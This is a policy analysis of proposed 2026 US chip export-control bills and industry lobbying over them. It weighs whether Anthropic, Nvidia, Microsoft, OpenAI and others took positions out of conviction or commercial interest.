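Anthropic backed three bills in 2026 that would tighten chip controls. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose 80 members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, asked Congress to drop all three. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress review sales of weaker ones. The Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips are, and the MATCH Act would restrict China's access to the machines it needs to make its own chips. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, the NDAA. The White House had helped keep the GAIN AI Act out of the previous year's bill.

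### Which chips the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, the month President Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In June 2026 he offered a later version as an amendment to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33 Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* (2026) would require the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to refuse every licence to sell the most capable chips to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba.

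The ban covers any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more, the same ceiling that BIS set for case-by-case review in January. For chips that first went on the market after 1 January 2026, the ban starts much lower, at the October 2023 thresholds. Nvidia therefore could not sell a new chip as fast as the H200 in China.

| Chip | TPP | Treatment under the June text |
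|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Congressional review |
| H200 | 15,824 | Congressional review |
| AMD MI325X | 20,918 | Congressional review |
| New chip as fast as an H200, first sold in 2027 | 15,824 | Ban |
| Blackwell B200 | 36,000 | Ban |

The H20 needs a review only because it reads memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, above the limit of 1.4. The ban on new chips sets no such limit, so Nvidia could still make another chip like the H20, slow at arithmetic and quick at reading memory, and apply for a licence to sell it. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that companies could not design future chips around the rules.

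The June text gives the ban no end date, but it stops BIS from changing the thresholds until 24 months after the Commerce Department sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a plan for staying ahead of China. This is probably why many people called it a two-year ban. The original bill, which Congress published in December 2025, set the period at 18 months, and senators returned to that figure in July, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item on the website of Senator Jim Banks, one of the bill's sponsors. Axios described the 18 months as a review period, but the review of an individual sale lasts only 30 days.

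ITI called 18 months "an eternity". At the recent rate of progress, Nvidia's best chips would become about twice as fast in that time. A fixed limit would therefore leave China's legal supply further behind, which is what supporters want.

### How Congress would review other sales

Before BIS could license the sale of an H200 or a similar chip to China, it would have to send the application and the draft licence to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. It would then have to wait 30 days, or 60 if it sent them between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer break. BIS would have to name the buyer and the quantity and certify that the sale would not:

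- help China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking;
- leave American buyers short of chips or memory;
- reduce America's lead over China in installed computing power;
- harm national security.

The second condition keeps the aim of the GAIN AI Act without its public notices or its strict test for late orders. The third could stop almost any sale if officials read it literally. If the United States has computing power equal to 7 million H100s and China has 1 million, roughly the present ratio, a sale of 100,000 H200s would cut the American lead from 7 times to 6.4 times. An official who favoured the sale could argue that the United States was adding chips faster than that, so the condition would restrain only an administration that already had doubts about selling.

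Mast's text also lets Congress stop a sale by passing a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Khawam says Mast borrowed this procedure from the law on arms exports. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under that law, and none has ultimately blocked a sale. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks and Elizabeth Warren introduced with four other senators in April, requires the 30 days' notice but leaves out the resolution. The omission matters little because Congress can always pass a law against a sale.

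The notice could give Congress more influence than a vote would. By custom, the State Department tells the committees about a planned arms sale 20 to 40 days before it formally notifies them, and it generally waits if a chairman or senior minority member objects. If the Commerce Department adopted the same custom, Warren alone could hold up a sale to Alibaba. The bill does not require the department to do so, but it would give senators the information they need to demand it.

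The June text would also cancel all existing licences for these sales to China, including those for the H200. BIS would then have to refuse new applications until 14 days after Congress received the strategy. The text sets no deadline for the strategy, so an administration that wanted to sell H200s would have an incentive to write it quickly.

Some critics argued that the bill intrudes on the president's authority over foreign affairs. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote "Correct" in response to a social media post that called the bill an attack on presidential power. The constitutional objection is weak because the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, and BIS has its authority only because Congress delegated it. Khawam also gives a close precedent. After worries about technology reaching China, Congress used the defence bill for fiscal year 1999 to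 move control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the State Department.

### An exemption for American cloud companies

The bill also revives the GAIN AI Act's exemption for American cloud companies that keep control of the chips they send abroad, with the same limits on foreign ownership and on computing power outside the United States. Khawam expects the exemption to suit Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

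These companies would also have to check who their customers are and guard against improper remote access, but BIS would decide how strict these measures had to be. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that during the later negotiations, Senator Dave McCormick backed language aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. BIS had addressed the same problem in its November rule, but a later administration could withdraw that rule without asking Congress.

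### Location checks and chipmaking machines

The Chip Security Act leaves most of the technical choices to the Commerce Department. Under a version offered by Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33 Offered by Mr. Huizenga of Michigan*, the department would first assess which methods could reliably verify what has happened to an exported chip. Faisal writes that the department would then require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Inventory monitoring could presumably mean software that reports which chips a data centre is running.

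The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would restrict sales to China of chipmaking equipment, specifically deep ultraviolet lithography machines and advanced etching tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the bill in April with five cosponsors from each party (U.S. House of Representatives, *MATCH Act*, 2026). China already can't buy the best lithography machines. Deep ultraviolet machines are older, but a factory can still make fairly advanced chips with them by printing the same layer in several steps.

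American controls on these tools work poorly alone because ASML, a Dutch company, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese one, also sell chipmaking equipment to China. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to match the American rules. If they didn't, the Commerce Department would have to impose controls without them, though the bill includes a national security waiver, according to Lokmat Times' *Bipartisan MATCH Act aims to tighten chip export controls*. The department could restrict foreign machines by extending American authority over goods made abroad, as it already does for chips made in Taiwan.

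Negotiators later softened the rules on servicing. An earlier version would have banned ASML and similar companies from maintaining restricted machines in China, but the revised version would require them to get American permission. These machines need regular repairs and spare parts, so a ban would gradually have reduced the output of factories China has already built. Under a licence requirement, the government could still refuse permission, but a president could also trade that permission for something else, as Trump did with the H20. ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

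Of the three bills, the MATCH Act responds most directly to Jensen Huang's complaint that the chip controls help Huawei. Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so limiting the equipment its suppliers can get would make it harder for Huawei to use the money it earns from those customers. Mast went further in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), saying that without these tools "China can't make their own chips". He exaggerated, since Chinese factories would keep the machines they already have.

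### From the committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved all three bills by large majorities. American Compass reports votes of 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act on 21 January, 42 to 0 for the Chip Security Act on 26 March, and 36 to 8 for the MATCH Act on 22 April. The Next Web reported that China's Commerce Ministry responded to the MATCH Act's progress by warning that the act would "severely disrupt the international economic and trade order".

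Over two days shortly before the January vote, about a dozen conservative influencers, including Laura Loomer and Brad Parscale, attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act online in very similar words. Two made the same typo, writing "AI" with a lowercase L instead of a capital I. Several called the bill a Democratic plan, though Mast and most of its cosponsors were Republicans. Khawam cites an investigation by the publication Model Republic, which found that some of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a firm that had previously organised undisclosed paid political campaigns.

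Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions". The similarity of the posts is good evidence that somebody coordinated them, but nobody has shown that Nvidia paid for them, and the company has not confirmed any connection. The campaign persuaded hardly anyone on the committee.

In July senior senators put the three bills in their manager's amendment, a package of changes they expect to add to the Senate's defence bill all at once. Axios reported that White House officials gave "technical assistance" with the wording. Officials often give such help on bills the president has not endorsed, and the administration had not stated a public position by mid-July. Still, the White House responded more mildly than it had to the GAIN AI Act.

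The package then stalled on 14 July, when Democrats voted against starting debate on the defence bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. Later that week Beijing denounced the chip measures, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had cleared only the Armed Services Committee, as Cooper and Burke (2026) show in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The chip bills had broad support among senior senators, but most senators had not voted on them.

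### The trade association's objections

Mike Flynn, a senior vice president at ITI, presented its position to the Senate Banking Committee in June, before ITI's letter to Congress in the autumn. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, Flynn (2026) said that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where some chips are, but that a government mandate to track them would suggest that Washington controls American technology. He pointed to Europe, where officials were considering whether they relied too much on foreign cloud services, partly because they feared an American "kill switch".

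Flynn's objection is about what customers believe. A location check doesn't need a kill switch, but a European ministry might still distrust a chip that reports its location to the American government. The objection is weaker for buyers in countries where smuggling is common, because they have few other sources of advanced chips.

Flynn also argued that Congress should not lock technical limits into law for years, because nobody can predict how chips will develop. He wanted BIS to set the limits and to have more staff and money. His argument matches a complaint about the AI OVERWATCH Act, and fixed limits may become outdated. But after the policy changes of 2025 and 2026, supporters of the bill did not trust the administration to keep any limit in place.

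On chipmaking equipment, ITI agreed with much of the case for the MATCH Act. Flynn complained that Dutch and Japanese rules let companies sell machines that American firms may not sell, and that China was using those machines to make AI chips. He wanted the government to persuade allies to adopt the same controls. The bill's sponsors also wanted allies to do this, but they wanted to set a deadline and threaten to act alone.

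Both sides also wanted a stronger BIS. ITI supported increasing the bureau's budget by $215 million, or about 90%. It also endorsed a bill by the Republican Michael McCaul, which drew praise from FDD Action (2026), a hawkish foreign-policy group that backed the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill would make BIS consult other agencies before restricting a product by direct notice to a company, as it did with the H20.

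### Anthropic leaves the association

ITI then wrote to both chambers' Armed Services committees, asking them to remove all three bills from the defence bill and arguing that the bills would hurt American dominance in world markets. Anthropic left ITI in September over its efforts to block the bills. Dario Amodei had endorsed the AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts in June, and the company now also supported the Chip Security Act.

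ITI said Anthropic had left because of the "broad consensus position" of its members and that its membership was "aligned" against the bills. The letter shows the association's position but is weaker evidence of each company's. Anthropic was a member when ITI sent the letter, so the members were not unanimous. A company that disliked only the MATCH Act might also have accepted a letter against all three bills.

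OpenAI, Google and Microsoft do not appear to have taken public positions of their own on the three bills. OpenAI said in 2025 that the existing chip controls on China should continue, but that does not show whether it wanted Congress to write them into law. Google had called for more money to enforce controls, and ITI also supported this.

Microsoft's silence is the most surprising, because it had publicly endorsed the GAIN AI Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act contains almost the same exemption for cloud companies. The exemption may have become less valuable in July, when BIS let Microsoft and seven other American companies send AI chips to the UAE without individual licences. Microsoft may also have objected to another part of the package. It has not publicly explained its silence, so ITI's letter does not prove that the company had changed its mind.

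### Nvidia, AMD and the supporters

In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were asking the White House to remove or soften the China provisions. They had good reason to try, since the White House had defeated the previous year's bill. Warren publicly warned that the companies' profits could override national security. In November Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, called for a defence bill without the chip measures, arguing in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that this would protect American technology without harming the AI chip industry.

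The bills would cost Nvidia little at first. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China, and by mid-November it had stopped shipping licensed H200s there. BIS already reviewed license applications for Blackwell chips with a presumption of denial. But Nvidia would lose the chance that the president might change his mind again, as he had twice in 2025, reopening the market first to the H20 and then to the H200.

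Supporters included the conservative groups American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, which wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise asking them to keep the three measures in the final defence bill. The White House had earlier called Scalise and other lawmakers about the GAIN AI Act.

FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) presented the ban as a way to write Trump's own prohibition on Blackwell sales into law, which made it easier for Republicans to vote for limits on a Republican president. The House Select Committee on the CCP had also recommended the MATCH Act in an April report, according to its *Moolenaar Backs House Committee’s Passage of Export Control Legislation*. Anthropic was therefore one member of a coalition whose other members already had strong reasons to favour the bills.

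### Huang's resignation and the December hearings

Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) predicted on 10 November that events at Nvidia would help the bills. Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) attributes the renewed push partly to Huang's reported affair with a suspected Chinese spy. A Justice Department official has said there is no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later.

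On 30 November, the day before Huang was due to face House members, Nvidia announced wider export-control and national security programmes (Dille 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). Faisal adds that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. The software had been optional, so this is a substantial change, and it brings Nvidia closer to what the Chip Security Act would require. But Nvidia decides which customers must use the software and could drop the requirement later.

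The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House committee on China interviewed Huang on 1 December. Two days later he was the only witness at a televised Senate Banking Committee hearing, *Protecting America’s AI Advantage*, where he acknowledged that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips.

At the hearing, Banks asked Huang about the GAIN AI Act. He said Nvidia had "spent $5 million dollars, hired dozens of lobbyists" against his bill, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment. Nvidia had fought the bill, but Banks's figure is almost exactly what the company disclosed for all its federal lobbying in 2025. The apparent change of position is more significant, since Huang's written statement had endorsed putting American buyers first. Banks, who had accused Huang of dismissing national security warnings, discussed his concerns about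 the testimony that evening on PBS News' *Huang knew chips went to China and 'wants to sell more'* (2026).

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to the bills shortly before the hearing began, so the hearing did not win him over. His approval mattered because his committee handles export controls, and negotiators usually consult a committee's chairman before adding measures in its field. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills, and Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed.

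Huang's troubles probably helped the bills most at this late stage. They came months too late to affect the committee votes or the Senate package. But bipartisan support had not been enough to save the GAIN AI Act in December 2025. A year later, a Republican leader who blocked the new bills for Nvidia would have had to defend that decision during an investigation into how the company's chips reached China. Another difference was that the White House had been less hostile to the 2026 bills since at least September.

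On the day of the Senate hearing, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that there was a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Darrell West of Brookings expected Trump to sign any defence bill that contained them, because Trump wanted more military spending and money for the Iran war. On 4 December the negotiators had not yet published the final text. Bloomberg expected them to release it within days, and both chambers would then have to pass it.

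## Do companies' positions follow their commercial interests?

Companies' positions mostly follow their commercial interests. Nvidia and AMD opposed rules that would reduce their sales, and Microsoft objected to limits on its own data centres abroad while backing limits on Nvidia's sales to China. Anthropic is the hardest case to judge because tighter controls help it against Chinese competitors, but it has also taken positions that cost it money or risked trouble with a supplier.

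A commercial interest can explain why a company holds a view without showing that the view is false. Jensen Huang would profit from selling chips to China, but such sales might still weaken Huawei. Dario Amodei's company would face weaker competition if Chinese labs ran short of chips, but China might still use the chips to build dangerous AI if it got them. The evidence about Huawei's factories or Chinese models is the same whoever cites it. Motives matter mainly when outsiders can't check a company's claims, such as those about its order book or customers. Outsiders then have good reason to trust the company less if it would benefit from a false claim.

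### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral and commercial motives can support the same rule, using the example of American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on religious grounds, which gives politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they profit when the legal shops close for a day. But the form of the rule matters a great deal to bootleggers, because a law that actually stopped people drinking would put them out of business.

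The GAIN AI Act fits this account well. Its security-minded supporters wanted fewer chips to reach China. Microsoft and Amazon also stood to get priority for chips, as The Decoder pointed out, and their data centres abroad would be exempt from individual licences. The exemption did nothing to keep chips out of China, so it is the part of the bill that commercial interest explains best.

Some opponents of the controls also have non-commercial reasons for their position. Libertarians object to export limits on principle, and some scholars fear that the limits will make conflict with China more likely. Nvidia profits if these opponents succeed, but that doesn't make them insincere or wrong. A company can also have both principled and commercial motives. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, may sincerely fear Chinese AI and still benefit when a Chinese competitor can't get chips.

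### What each company stood to gain or lose

| Company | Effect of tighter controls | What interest alone would predict | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Loses a market that once brought in 13% of its revenue | Oppose them | Opposed the diffusion rule and the GAIN AI Act, and tried to soften the 2026 bills |
| AMD | Loses China sales, worth about $1.5 billion in 2025 by its own estimate | Oppose them, and let Nvidia take the criticism | Accepted the need for controls, but joined Nvidia in trying to soften the 2026 bills |
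| Anthropic | Faces weaker Chinese competitors and gets slightly more chips | Support them quietly, because it uses Nvidia's chips | Campaigned openly for them |
| OpenAI | Gets the same benefits, but limits on the Gulf would disrupt its plans | Accept limits on China and oppose caps elsewhere | Did so in March 2025, then said little about China |
| Microsoft | Gets more chips, but worldwide caps would limit its data centres | Back limits on China and oppose caps elsewhere | Opposed the caps, backed the GAIN AI Act and took no public position on the 2026 bills |
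| Amazon | Has much the same interests as Microsoft, and designs its own chips | The same | Backed the GAIN AI Act in private |
| Google | Depends less on Nvidia because it designs its own chips | Stay out of the dispute over Nvidia's sales | Asked for controls that keep American companies competitive, and took no position on the GAIN AI Act |

Predictions like these are easy to make after the event. If Anthropic had opposed the controls, a critic could have said it was protecting its supply of Nvidia chips. OpenAI had reasons both to speak about China and to keep quiet, so hardly anything it did there would have contradicted the prediction in its row. More useful evidence comes from cases where a company acted against an obvious interest, or where two companies with similar interests behaved differently.

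AMD and Nvidia have similar interests, and they differ more in tone than in what they ask for. Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with Chinese labs, but only Anthropic has campaigned against chip sales to China. OpenAI had more to lose by campaigning. It had plans in the Gulf, and in 2025 it agreed to buy six gigawatts of AMD's processors over five years, with an option to acquire 10% of AMD, according to a Revolving Door Project profile of Lisa Su. If OpenAI used that option, it would share in anything AMD earned in China.

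### Lobbying by companies other than Nvidia

The table shows what six companies reported spending on federal lobbying across all subjects. Most of the 2025 figures come from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Most of the 2026 figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting.

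| Company | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $9.0 million | $8.8 million |
| Google | $7.0 million | $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | $4.4 million | About $5 million |
| AMD | $3.2 million | $1.0 million in the first quarter |
| Anthropic | $1.8 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $1.8 million | $2.2 million |

Nvidia spent $3.3 million in the first of these periods and about $2.5 million in the second. Anthropic spent more than Nvidia in the first half of 2026, although Nvidia is far larger. Amazon and Google spent the most, but they also lobby on competition law, privacy, taxes and many other issues, so their totals are a poor measure of their lobbying on chips.

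AMD's filings suggest a clearer link between lobbying and commercial interests. In the first quarter of 2025, AMD (2025) reported spending $590,000 and named no bill on chip exports. In April, the government began requiring a licence to export AMD's MI308 chip. By the fourth quarter, AMD (2026) was spending $1.67 million and naming the GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act. Quiver Quantitative (2026), a website that tracks political data, shows that AMD added the AI OVERWATCH Act the next quarter. AMD also lobbied on other subjects, but the timing strongly suggests that the chip rules caused much of the increase. AMD spent about $4.9 million in 2025, almost as much as Nvidia, although it has been quieter in public. Only a small part of that total was the $80,000 a quarter it paid the outside firm Cornerstone.

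Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among Anthropic's main lobbying subjects in the second quarter of 2026. The main subjects it lists for OpenAI include copyright and cloud computing but not chip exports. Some of Anthropic's spending on export controls may have been in self-defence, because the Commerce Department had put controls on the company's own models in June.

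Spending kept rising that summer. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, calculates in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own reports, as collected in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have counted the fees of outside lobbying firms twice, since the companies' totals should already include them. Its growth rates are probably more reliable than its total.

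Anthropic has spent heavily to get stricter chip controls. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, whom POGO also quotes, complains that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that is not true on this issue.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies with majority Chinese ownership. OpenAI had blocked users in China the year before, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's ban the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic went further than OpenAI by restricting customers based on ownership as well as location. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that the ban also covers these companies' operations in other countries, because Anthropic thought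 foreign subsidiaries could be used to get its technology for military purposes.

An Anthropic executive estimated that the ban would cost the company "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". Anthropic's annualized revenue was then a little over $5 billion, so a loss of $200 million would have been about 4% of it. In a February 2026 statement about its work for the Department of War, Anthropic put the cost at "several hundred million dollars" and cited the ban as an example of acting against its short-term interest. Outsiders can't check either figure, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to stress its patriotism to a military customer.

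The ban also benefited Anthropic. The company accuses Chinese labs of training their models on Claude's answers, and selling to fewer Chinese-owned companies makes that harder. The ban let Anthropic answer the criticism that it wanted only Nvidia to make sacrifices, although China had provided 13% of Nvidia's revenue, about three times the share that Anthropic gave up. But if Anthropic had wanted only to hold back its competitors, it could have kept selling to Chinese-owned companies while lobbying against chip sales. The ban is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic believes what it says about China.

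### Weaker competitors and cheaper chips

Keeping chips from China leaves more for American buyers, but this helps Anthropic only slightly. Introl estimates that the January 2026 policy would have let China buy about 900,000 H200s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 chips to provide as much computing power as 23 million H100s. If other buyers got all the chips meant for China, their supply would grow by about 4%, and the extra chips would be an older model. Anthropic also runs its models on Google's and Amazon's chips, as Chip Briefing's *Daily* notes, so Nvidia's prices affect only part of its costs.

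Weaker Chinese competition could be worth much more to Anthropic. Chinese labs publish good models that anyone can run without paying an American developer, which limits what Anthropic can charge. But OpenAI and Google would gain too, whoever paid for the lobbying. A company that cared only about profit would be tempted to stay on good terms with Nvidia and let someone else campaign. Anthropic may have got other benefits from lobbying, such as a better reputation with officials and with safety-minded researchers who might want to work there.

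A more suspicious explanation is that Anthropic is fighting on behalf of Google and Amazon. Both own part of Anthropic, supply it with computing power, and design chips that compete with Nvidia's. They depend much less than Nvidia does on selling chips to China, so the controls mostly hurt their competitor. But Google belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, the trade association that asked Congress to drop the 2026 chip bills, and Anthropic quit the association over this fight (Curi, 2026, *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*). Google also didn't publicly support Anthropic, which it could have done if it had wanted Anthropic to win.

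### Money from Nvidia and the Gulf

On 18 November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic while the two companies were on opposite sides of the GAIN AI Act. Microsoft promised up to $5 billion in the same deal, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's cloud, which uses Nvidia's chips.

Two months after Nvidia's investment in Anthropic, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and in June 2026 he endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act. This is hard to explain if Anthropic simply says what suits its investors. Speaking out was less risky than it looks, though, because Nvidia would have damaged its own investment by cutting off Anthropic's supply. The dispute evidently did not stop Nvidia from investing in a company it had accused of seeking regulatory capture.

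Amodei compromised more over money from the Gulf. In July 2025 WIRED published a message in which he told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay among the leading developers without some of it.

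Amodei clearly put commercial need first in that decision, but he kept his position on chips. In the same message he said he still opposed large AI data centres in the Gulf because it was dangerous to give authoritarian governments control over part of the AI supply chain. He argued that an investor with no control over the company gets a share of the profits but not the technology. The distinction is reasonable, though he recognised that hoping for further investment might make other requests harder to refuse. He was writing to employees rather than Congress, so the message is better evidence of his views than his public essays are.

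### Controls on Anthropic's own models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the models of Anthropic, which had supported such controls on chips. Customers lost access while the company negotiated. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) explained that investors worried because Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depend on customers worldwide using their best models. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards.

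Anthropic kept supporting the chip bills even after the department had just cut off its customers. A company that liked export controls only when they hurt others might have become less keen on them. Anthropic's support is only moderate evidence of conviction, because the bills would cost it little and would take decisions away from that department.

Amodei has also given $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on election campaigns but can't give money to candidates. Amodei is a founder with a large stake in Anthropic and might gain from the policies the super PAC supports, so the gift doesn't settle whether his motives are commercial.

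### Opposing one control and backing another

Microsoft opposed the diffusion rule's caps in February 2025 and endorsed the GAIN AI Act that autumn. Both positions would have helped it get chips and install them where it wanted. They also fit a security policy of keeping chips from China and supplying friendly countries freely, which is roughly what Brad Smith had recommended. It is therefore impossible to tell from these two positions alone whether Microsoft cared more about security or about its data centres.

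Microsoft's silence on the AI OVERWATCH Act in 2026 is more informative. The bill would do more than the GAIN AI Act to keep chips out of China, so supporting it would have made sense on security grounds. But after the UAE decision in July, Microsoft had less to gain from the bill's exemption for cloud companies. It may dislike some other part of the package, but on the available evidence its enthusiasm for limits on China varied with what it could get in return.

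Amazon, which backed the GAIN AI Act only in private, apparently did not think the security case was worth a public dispute with Nvidia.

### Computing power as a measure of danger

Gupta and Reddie argue in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that companies can easily renegotiate US export controls because of how the US government defines the danger of AI. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. Officials like this measure because they can count chips and inspect data centres, while an army's intentions are much harder to observe.

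Some dangerous systems need so little computing power that limits on H200 sales would not prevent them. Gupta and Reddie's main example is Ukraine's army, which uses models about 1,000 times smaller than the smallest large language models. These models run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Gupta and Reddie also cite Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset for training software to find radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

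Gupta and Reddie base their political argument on the fact that the government has never defined what would make an AI system a weapon. Without a definition, nobody can show that a given chip threshold is too high or too low, so officials and companies argue about sales, investment and competitiveness instead. When the Commerce Department withdrew the diffusion rule, it cited burdens on business and harm to diplomacy but did not discuss the misuse the rule was meant to prevent. A few months later, the administration allowed H200 sales to China in return for a share of the money. Gupta and Reddie add that rules about infrastructure give more influence to the few companies that own it.

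Much of this matches what happened. The January 2026 thresholds were just above the level of the chips President Trump had already promised to allow. The diffusion rule's percentage limits let the largest cloud companies place the most chips abroad.

Supporters of the controls can answer that they worry more about frontier models, which require many advanced chips. The criticism is stronger against the original 2022 controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified largely by citing military uses. Gupta and Reddie claim only that computing power can't replace a definition of the danger, not that it is irrelevant.

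Gupta and Reddie want independent evaluators to test what AI systems can do, for example in designing toxic chemicals or attacking software, and export licences for new chips to depend on whether the hardware speeds up such work. But a faster general-purpose chip speeds up nearly all of it, so officials might well end up limiting processing power again. Companies would also lobby over the choice of tests. Gupta and Reddie accept that developers could train their systems to pass, and that central testing could favour whoever had the best access to it.

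Even a clearer definition might not have stopped the bargaining. Twenty former officials and security experts told the administration why the H20 was useful to China, and it allowed the chip's sale anyway. A president can trade a control for money or rare earths however well the rule defines the danger, unless Congress has removed the president's power to make that decision.

### Rivalry with China as an argument against regulation

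*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how companies and politicians use the contest with China to oppose safety rules at home. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls their view the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. It rests on the assumptions that a lead will last, that rules greatly slow innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer.

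Abiri rejects the claims that abandoning AI safeguards gives a country a lasting lead, encourages investment and improves security. The measured gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country that abandons its safeguards may gain only a few months' advantage. Clear rules can speed up investment by reducing uncertainty about who is liable for harm. Without safeguards, dangerous abilities such as help with making biological weapons spread to everyone. Abiri thinks these claims survive because technology companies want less oversight and politicians want a simple story. The article quotes OpenAI's March 2025 warning to the White House about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". In the same submission, OpenAI asked for relief from state AI laws.

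Showing that a belief serves someone's interests doesn't refute it, so Abiri's case depends on the three factual arguments. The argument about leads is the most relevant to chips because it also counts against Anthropic. If leads disappear within months, export controls give little extra time for safety work. But the 13-month period ended in early 2025, when the controls were still loose, and more recent estimates put the American lead at six to nine months.

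Anthropic wants a lead over China so that developers can go more slowly. Abiri attacks a different position, which is wanting a lead in order to escape safety rules. Nvidia is closer to Abiri's description, because it has cited competition with China as a reason to remove limits on its own sales.

### How to tell conviction from interest

One sign that a company believes in its position is that it gives up business its competitors keep. Anthropic did this when it turned away Chinese-owned customers, even if it gained something in return. Nvidia has made no comparable sacrifice for its belief that the world should run on American technology, because acting on that belief is also profitable. Huang's behaviour so far therefore can't prove that he is sincere, though he may be entirely so.

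Another sign that a company's position doesn't just follow its commercial interests is that it keeps the position when those interests change. Anthropic kept supporting the chip bills after Nvidia invested in it and after the government restricted Anthropic's models. Microsoft stopped speaking publicly about limits on China in a year when it had less to gain from them. Huang accepted in December 2026 that Americans should get the best chips first, but by then Nvidia expected no revenue from China and was under investigation by Congress, so this is weak evidence that he changed his mind.

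It also matters whether a company follows its own reasoning when the conclusion is inconvenient. Nvidia insisted that chips were plentiful but fought a bill that would have cost it little if that were true. OpenAI proposed favouring countries committed to democratic AI, then chose the UAE as its first foreign partner. Amodei took money from governments whose power he says he fears, but still held that they should not host the largest data centres.

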